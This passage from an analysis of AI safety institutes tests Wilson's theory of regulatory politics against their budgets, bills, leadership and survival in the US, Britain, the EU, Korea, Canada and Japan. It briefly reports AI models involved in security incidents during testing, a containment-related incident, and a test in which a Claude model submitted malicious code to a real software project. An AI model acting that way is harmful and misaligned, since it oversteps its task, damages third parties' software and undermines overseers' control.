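According to Daws, Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This matters more for the institute than the Force's name or membership. American finance already has such organisations. One of them, FINRA, is a private body that writes rules for brokers and disciplines those who break them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair.

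An industry body of this kind might take over the writing of standards, one of the institute's two main jobs, and leave the institute with a smaller role. Or it might need an independent laboratory to check its members' claims, and the institute would be an obvious choice. FINRA has some force because a federal regulator backs it. The Accord has no similar backing, so a developer could presumably ignore a standard it disliked.

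The Accord is closer to client politics than anything the institute has done. The companies gain a say in their own rules and a public commitment they can point to, while the public bears the risk if the commitment means little. The Accord could become the kind of light supervision that Richard Olney advised the railways to keep. It would be unfair to assume this after only a few months, but a government that doesn't explain how it will check on the companies gives people reason to make the comparison.

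### A unanimous vote and an unsettled budget

Congress has been friendlier to the institute than the administration's treatment of it might suggest. On 18 June 2026, Obernolte introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would amend a 2020 law on AI research to establish the institute by statute. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously a week after its introduction.

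The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation, and for fiscal 2026 it appropriated up to $10 million. Even $20 million a year is only about six cents for each American.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for all the work the bill would give the institute, and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. He withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the funding level to endanger the bill's later progress. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations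 as well. The committee had agreed that the institute should exist but postponed deciding how much funding it should get.

The House Science Committee did accept one amendment, according to its record of the meeting. The proposal, from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, would legally require the institute to assess trends in autonomous AI research, meaning AI research done by AI systems themselves. This subject is closely related to the worries about loss of control that helped lead to the institute's creation.

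The bill also offers an unusually clean test of Wilson's scheme, because its sponsor put the institute into a different package in the same month. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with Lori Trahan, would also establish the institute by statute. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the act would give the institute $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. But the act also includes the three-year pause on state laws and the binding duties for large developers.

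Democrats in Congress joined the safety groups in objecting to the pause, while some Republicans said regulation could hold back innovation. Nobody on the Science Committee voted against the institute when it came up on its own. Members were evidently fighting over state laws and binding rules, and had little objection to a small testing office. This supports treating the institute's existence as majoritarian politics and gatekeeping as a contest between organised groups.

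A unanimous committee vote is weak evidence of lasting support in Congress, however. Congress passed the 1966 car safety law without opposition, then spent decades arguing about what the agency could do. The members of the Science Committee also know the institute better than most of their colleagues, and they did not have to find the money for it.

OpenAI is the most important outside supporter to have spoken up. By August it had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and backing. The request weakens the earlier impression that developers valued the service but would not campaign for it, although one company's public statement takes little effort.

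### Where the bills stand

In July, Obernolte and others turned the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require risk management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with requirements that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Its sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace a patchwork of state rules, so the dispute over state laws continues even though the safety rules are now separate from the rest of the package.

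Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte has since joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to offer a broad package of AI measures. PYMNTS (2026) describes it as something of a placeholder until the next Congress meets in January, because several committees would have to approve different parts of it with little time left.

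The institute bill appears to have got no further than committee, so in December 2026 the American institute still has no statute of its own. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again.

### Is Obernolte a policy entrepreneur?

Obernolte has worked on the institute bill, the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the package with Lieu, and has found Democratic partners for all of them. If the institute gets a statute, he will probably deserve more credit than anyone else. He told a hearing that the institute's evaluations are essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", the agencies that each oversee one field, such as medicines or aviation. If these agencies came to rely on the institute's tests, they would lose something if it closed, and the institute would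 gain the kind of invested user that Patashnik thinks makes a reform last.

Yet Obernolte behaves more like a broker between organised sides than like Ralph Nader. He speaks of American leadership and clear rules for developers as well as catastrophic risk, and his largest proposal gave the industry relief from state laws in exchange for federal duties. A broker may be more useful in interest-group politics, where a measure needs acceptance from both sides, but brokering also means the institute's future can become a bargaining chip.

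Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who joined in releasing the draft, is closer to Wilson's type in one respect. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, he pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containment, which means keeping an AI system inside the limits its developer has set (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Wilson described this tactic of using a recent scare to strengthen a bill before attention moves on. But one congressman in the minority party can't schedule a vote, and the bill's backers have not yet produced an equivalent of the 1966 car safety law.

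### Whether the alarms of 2026 restarted the cycle

Public alarm returned in 2026. By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, although McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick path to a law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives an important reason, Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

Wilson wrote that factors such as a scare, press coverage, an unusually large majority in Congress or a vigorous president can help a measure of this kind pass despite its opponents. In 2026 its supporters had a scare and plenty of press coverage, but they had no such majority, and President Trump, though vigorous, opposed it. The scare led to steps that a president can take alone: a voluntary pact, a task force with no statutory powers and a promised report from Trump's council of science advisers on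 the risks.

Some of the support in Congress also had causes other than alarm, such as competition with China and the wish for a single national rulebook. The Science Committee approved the institute bill in June, two months before Subramanyam cited the Hugging Face incident.

The cycle has restarted with renewed attention, but the institute has not yet received the money or authority that should follow. The delay is not unusual, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission also waited for its larger budgets after the toy recalls. The institute's next appropriation and the first months of the new Congress will be a fairer test than the autumn of 2026.

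### The score so far

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 | The deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention to government testing falls | Undecided | New incidents revived interest before a long quiet period could test the forecast |
| 2. Committed leaders leave and posts turn over or stay empty | Borne out | The institute had no permanent director from July to at least November 2026 |
| 3. The task shifts towards what the tested firms accept | Undecided | Reports on models stopped, but nobody has shown that developers wanted this |
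| 4. Money and authority stagnate until a new alarm | Borne out so far | Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 and again in fiscal 2026 |
| 5. Purpose survives only if a statute, staff or allies replace the founders | Undecided | Outsiders can't see whether the institute still does serious safety testing |
| Rival: as client politics, the institute prospers by serving developers | Contradicted so far | The budget is flat and the top post is empty, despite OpenAI's request |

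The second forecast was that posts would stay empty because politicians had lost interest. Posts did stay empty, but in 2026 the White House was taking more interest in the institute and drawing its senior staff closer. Wilson's table sorts policies by which groups outside government gain or lose from them, so it is poorly suited to predicting a struggle within the executive branch. Terry Moe came closer, since he expected presidents to add their own controls to agencies. Lutnick and the White House could rearrange the institute easily because its founders had left nothing in law to prevent it.

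The fourth result is solid but unsurprising, because small offices often keep the same budget for a few years under any kind of politics. Inflation has also made $10 million worth somewhat less than it was in 2024. Now that alarm has returned, the prediction that new alarms bring new money can be tested. If appropriations stay near $10 million through fiscal 2028 despite the events of 2026, that prediction will look wrong.

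The sequence of publications gives the third forecast some support. The institute published a comparison of a Chinese company's models with American ones, which American developers had no reason to dislike, and less than a year later it stopped publishing such reports. This fits an institute that avoided offending American firms, but it also fits one whose new managers in the White House preferred secrecy, or one where nobody had the authority to sign off a report. OpenAI's call for a stronger institute is slight evidence against the idea that developers wanted it to stay quiet. An account from current or former staff of who ordered the halt would probably settle the matter.

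No one can score the fifth forecast while the institute's work is hidden. Three things could replace the founders, but the statute is stuck in the House, some staff have left, and the allies are a few legislators and one developer that has spoken up. The forecast therefore implies that the founding purpose is fading. Evidence that the institute had spent 2026 testing models rigorously and telling the White House unwelcome things would count strongly against the forecast.

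The client politics forecast has done badly on money and leadership, the two measures that best distinguish it from the main forecasts. Its record could still improve, because OpenAI's request is what a client would do, and a self-regulatory body might give developers a stronger reason to want a government tester. Obernolte's bill offers a test, because it would give the institute money and a legal basis without relief from state laws. A developer that values the testing for its own sake would be expected to lobby for the bill when the new Congress meets, while one that wants the institute mainly as part of a bargain over state laws will save its effort for the larger package.

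## The British institute and others tested against the predictions

Wilson based his scheme on American politics, where a single legislator can draft a safety bill, hold hearings on it and shame colleagues into voting for it. A British backbencher has few chances to do this. The cabinet normally has a majority in the House of Commons, controls most of its timetable, and can set up or close many public bodies without a new law. The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* calls the ability to reshape departments "at the stroke of a pen" one of a prime minister's most powerful tools.

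Costs and benefits should still influence who lobbies, since a developer facing a large fine has as much reason to resist in London as in Washington. But everyone has to persuade the same few ministers, so a British policy entrepreneur is usually a minister or somebody a minister listens to. A convinced government can pass a strict law without an exceptional majority, but if the government loses interest, no committee chairman can save the agency.

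On this reasoning, British agencies should be in great danger of closure when the other party takes over. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested this on 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They used budget speeches to place each government on a left–right scale, and measured how far a body's current government was from the one that created it. They expected greater distance to make closure much more likely, but found an effect close to zero.

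Greasley and Hanretty suggest that each party may spare the other's agencies in the hope of similar treatment later. Another possibility is that agencies follow new ministers' wishes so closely that closing them would be pointless. The Food Standards Agency, which Labour set up in 2000 after a decade of food scares, survived even though it was less compliant and early on declined to support ministers' claims about the health benefits of organic food. The coalition government of 2010 considered abolishing it but only took away some of its work, including food labelling, on which the agency had argued against retailers' interests. Greasley and Hanretty think the need to keep food regulation credible saved it. When horse meat turned up in ready meals a few years later, the government's auditors linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

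Other research on parliamentary systems is less reassuring. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) found that British ministers tended to close their predecessors' executive agencies, and that agencies less dependent on the government's budget had some protection. *The Politics of Structural Reform*, a thesis on 142 Norwegian agencies, found that agencies were at much higher risk after a change of government. The two British studies can both be right, because Greasley and Hanretty excluded executive agencies.

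The British AI institute belongs to neither group. It is a unit inside a ministry, so ministers can change its work without closing it, and this is a more likely threat than abolition.

### Three prime ministers

The institute began as a task force that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million in funding and the investor Ian Hogarth as chair. Sunak made it a permanent institute that November, around the time of his summit at Bletchley Park. Eight months later Labour won a general election, and Keir Starmer became prime minister.

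The change of government in Britain was easier for the institute than the one in Washington, because the new government wanted to strengthen it. Labour had supported testing in opposition and had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a forthcoming bill would make developers' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

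Kyle renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its official remit, but the remaining dangers were among those that had led Sunak to create it.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). UnHerd (2026) reports that an unnamed adviser had already told the *Financial Times* that Burnham's team planned to revamp the country's AI strategy and move away from what it saw as a model centred on the United States. A new prime minister who wants to break with the last one's policy is the kind of successor who might close an inherited agency. Burnham instead gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table and made the institute more prominent.

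Its leaders have changed too. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, succeeded the first director, Oliver Ilott, on an interim basis. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). One of them, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI while the government was founding the institute. So a member of the founding team was helping to run it under the other main party, which is close to the opposite of what Wilson's theory predicts.

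Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put the institute's technical staff at over a hundred. He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison overstates the institute's power, because factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, while the institute can't make a developer hand over a model.

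The AI Security Institute also has no statute of its own. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That description may be out of date, because the government published Narayan's speech under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

### Eight times the American budget

In October 2025 the institute's department planned to give it £66 million for that financial year and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). That was a 9% cut in annual funding, and inflation would further reduce its real value. According to a footnote, the money was meant "to maintain current operations".

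A year later the government changed its mind and announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), half of what the institute had expected to receive over those four years. The government gave no timetable for spending the money, but spreading it evenly over the three years from April 2027 would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

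The increase followed a new scare. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that concern had grown after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. The sequence of a flat budget, a scare and then more money closely fits Wilson's theory. One episode could still be a coincidence, since a new chancellor was also writing a first Budget and wanted to present a distinctive approach to AI.

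The same newspaper converts £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, which agrees with ABC News's report that the American institute's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget. Britain has roughly a fifth as many people as the United States, so it spends about $1.17 per person each year on its institute, around forty times the three cents the United States spends.

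Even $1.17 is too little for taxpayers to organise against, so on cost both institutes remain in the majoritarian cell of Wilson's table. The table can't explain a gap this large between two agencies whose costs and benefits are so similarly distributed.

### Seventeen days without new models

Funding doesn't guarantee the British institute access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days.

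For those 17 days the institute had its staff, budget and government's support, but the White House had interrupted its main task. A longer interruption would have left the institute in existence but taken away more of its purpose than any British minister has tried to. None of Wilson's four kinds of politics covers this case, because the pressure came from a foreign government rather than a domestic group that stood to gain or lose.

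A British law compelling developers to share models would have been of limited help. A company could have had a legal duty in Britain and a request from its own country's president to ignore it. It might have delayed its British launch until the dispute was over.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on testing before release. They want it to help build up Britain's AI assurance industry, made up of firms that check AI systems for customers and regulators. The industry employs about 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The institute could define what firms must be able to do before they test AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those that qualify.

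Basing firms' certificates on the institute's requirements would give the institute the organised beneficiaries it lacks. Other governments' institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, but they could keep using the code if the institute closed. A firm whose certificate depended on the institute's requirements would have much more to lose. It would also have a reason to lobby for requirements that suited it, which would introduce some client politics. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the new role would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

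### Burnham's compact and the missing bill

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines.

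The institute has a large part in this plan. It is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its help to other countries and to the companies. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

He did not announce an AI bill. The only legislation his office mentioned was a cyber security bill covering essential services, data centres and IT providers. By then, Labour's promise of binding rules was more than two years old. In a House of Lords debate in January, one speaker complained that the government had stalled and left companies unsure what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that ministers were still struggling in October to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A few days later, Narayan made a vague promise to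 "legislate wherever necessary".

The delay is good evidence that Wilson's distinction between cheap and costly measures also applies in Britain. A government with a large majority could have passed the bill at almost any time since 2024, so the obstacles that slow American legislation can't explain the delay. Ministers funded a testing institute but held back from imposing costs on a few powerful companies. They may have feared losing investment or provoking Washington, and some may have doubted that they knew the right rules.

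A body without legal powers may still achieve a lot in Britain. *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue* discusses a comparison of environmental regulation by the political scientist David Vogel, who found the American approach far more legalistic than the British one but saw no clear evidence that either country's policies worked better. However, the British regulators Vogel studied had legal powers when they negotiated, whereas the institute can offer only its expertise and its government's goodwill.

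### Why the institute has lasted

The British institute places little burden on developers, which probably explains why there has been no serious campaign against it. This doesn't explain its extra money, because the American institute is just as easy on developers and its budget has stayed flat. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though it placed no burden on companies.

Recasting the British institute as a security body may have helped it more, because few politicians want to be seen cutting security spending. The House of Lords Library quotes a speech that names the institute alongside the intelligence agencies MI5 and GCHQ as organisations that should be thinking about how to defend the country against future AI. The Treasury listed the institute's £120 million under "AI Security", beside money for biological and cyber defence.

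But the timing does not fit this explanation well. Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, and eight months later its department planned to cut its budget and then hold it flat. If the word "security" had persuaded the Treasury to spend more, the budget should have risen then. The label may have made the institute easier to defend and more acceptable to an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety, without bringing it more money.

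The best-supported explanation is that ministers use what the institute knows. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange in which Burnham read aloud from the directors' letter, which he had received the day before. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham's warnings about self-improving AI drew on the institute's advice and on his conversations with the heads of the laboratories.

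Britain also has a particular need for such advice. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and most other leading developers are American or Chinese. A skilled testing institute gives a British prime minister something to contribute at the G20 and a way to get the companies' attention, which an American president can get without an institute.

Most of this evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, so it does little to explain why the institute survived 2024 and 2025, when Labour's earlier support for testing may have been enough. Expertise also offers limited protection. In Greasley and Hanretty's data, bodies that existed to provide expertise had about three-quarters of the yearly risk of closure faced by bodies that represented citizens or consumers, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Regulators had only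 half the risk faced by those representative bodies.

The institute has kept publishing, even though its dependence on ministers could have made it timid. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the letter Burnham asked it to release warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. That warning was probably unwelcome to developers. In October the institute had also published an investigation of its own test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, an episode that embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic.

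In both cases the institute's candour suited the government, or at least didn't harm it. A finding that undermined a minister's plans, such as a serious flaw in a model the government had just bought for the health service, would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

### Brussels and binding powers

The EU's AI Office fits entrepreneurial politics more closely than any other body discussed here. Its powers over general-purpose models impose costs on a few companies and spread the benefits across about 450 million people. As Wilson would expect, the AI Act had determined sponsors: Thierry Breton championed it as a European commissioner, and Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei steered it through the European Parliament. ChatGPT's sudden success caused alarm. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of the underlying models, partly to protect young European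 AI companies.

Two of those sponsors left office in 2024, Tudorache when his term in Parliament ended and Breton when he resigned in September. Resistance then grew in the way Wilson's theory predicts. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the law, though most other leading developers signed all or part of it. The same month, the heads of dozens of large European companies called for a two-year pause in applying the law's main obligations.

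That November, the Commission made a concession to business by proposing to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The same package proposed a bigger supervisory role for the AI Office. That is a better result for the Office than Wilson's account of regulators without allies would suggest. The statute is a plausible reason, since somebody would have to enforce it and large companies often prefer one enforcer to 27 national ones.

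The statute protects the AI Office's work more than the Office itself. It gives the powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission, which created the Office by its own decision in January 2024 and could reorganise it. A future Commission would still have to enforce the law, much as the Environmental Protection Agency still had its legal duties when Anne Gorsuch left, but it could enforce it weakly. The Office's full powers date only from August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether its stated preference for talking to companies before punishing them is ordinary good practice or the start of a retreat from enforcement.

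### Seoul, Ottawa and Tokyo

South Korea's institute lost the government that founded it within seven months. It opened on 27 November 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached Yoon within weeks, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the main opposition party won the election that June.

By then the institute had a legal basis, because in December 2024, during the crisis, the National Assembly had passed a framework law on AI that provides for a safety institute. Lee's party held a majority in the assembly and had voted for the law, so the incoming government inherited an institute that its own party had already approved. The Korean case therefore shows that an institute can survive a change of party, but not that a statute would have protected it from a hostile government.

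Justin Trudeau's Liberal government launched Canada's AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about 24 Canadian cents per person each year. A bill that would have regulated powerful AI systems died in January 2025, when Trudeau suspended Parliament before stepping down. His successor, Mark Carney, from the same party, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. The institute outlasted the bill, as one would predict from who bears the costs of each.

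Japan's institute opened in February 2024 under Fumio Kishida and had worked under two more prime ministers by the end of 2025, all three from the Liberal Democratic Party. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and relies on guidance and cooperation, with no fines for developers. An institute that writes guides and helps companies test their products fits easily into that policy and gives nobody a reason to attack it.

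### Scores across countries

| Forecast | United States | Britain | European Union | Canada, Japan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attention to government testing falls | Undecided | Undecided: new incidents revived attention | Undecided | Undecided |
| 2. Committed leaders leave and posts turn over or stay empty | Borne out | Mostly contradicted: one of Sunak's advisers is now a director | Weak support: two of the law's sponsors left | Undecided |
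| 3. The task shifts towards what firms accept | Undecided | Contradicted so far: the institute still publishes warnings | Undecided: full powers are only months old | Undecided |
| 4. Money and authority stagnate until a new alarm | Borne out so far | Borne out for money: flat plans in 2025, £120 million after the incidents of 2026 | Undecided: new powers followed a timetable set in 2024 | Undecided |
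| 5. Purpose survives only if a statute, staff or allies replace the founders | Undecided | Consistent: it has skilled staff and ministers who use them | Consistent: it has a statute | Undecided |
| Rival: the institute prospers by serving developers | Contradicted so far | Partly borne out: it is growing, but its main client is the government | Poor fit: companies asked for delay | Undecided |

Britain's result on the fifth forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any institute that keeps its purpose will have some capable staff. The forecast is hard to contradict unless analysts decide in advance how many staff, and of what quality, count as a replacement for the founders. The rival forecast is also hard to contradict. Wilson's clients were organised groups outside government, and if the prime minister can count as a client too, the theory could explain the success of nearly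 any agency.

Survival so far is also weak evidence, because the six national institutes and EU offices in the table could easily have lasted this long without special protection. As far as is publicly known, all six are still open, and by December 2026 they had existed for a combined total of about 16 years. If each had faced the 3.9% yearly risk of closure of an average American agency in Lewis's data, the chance that none would have closed is about 53%. Greasley and Hanretty counted 420 closures in 5,713 agency-years, a yearly risk of about 7.4%, although they included mergers and other reorganisations. At that rate, the chance is still just under 30%.

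The six cases also influence each other, so counting each institute as a separate test of Wilson's theory would exaggerate the evidence. Other governments copied the British and American institutes, the same incidents alarmed all the governments in 2026, and most of the institutes test models from the same few companies. A single request from the White House interrupted the British institute's work, and a longer ban could affect several countries at once.

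Almost none of these institutes has faced a new government that wanted to close it. Labour supported testing before it took office, Lee's party had voted for the Korean law, and the same parties stayed in power in Canada and Japan. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. A new government that thought the institute wasted money or irritated Washington could close it without repealing any law.
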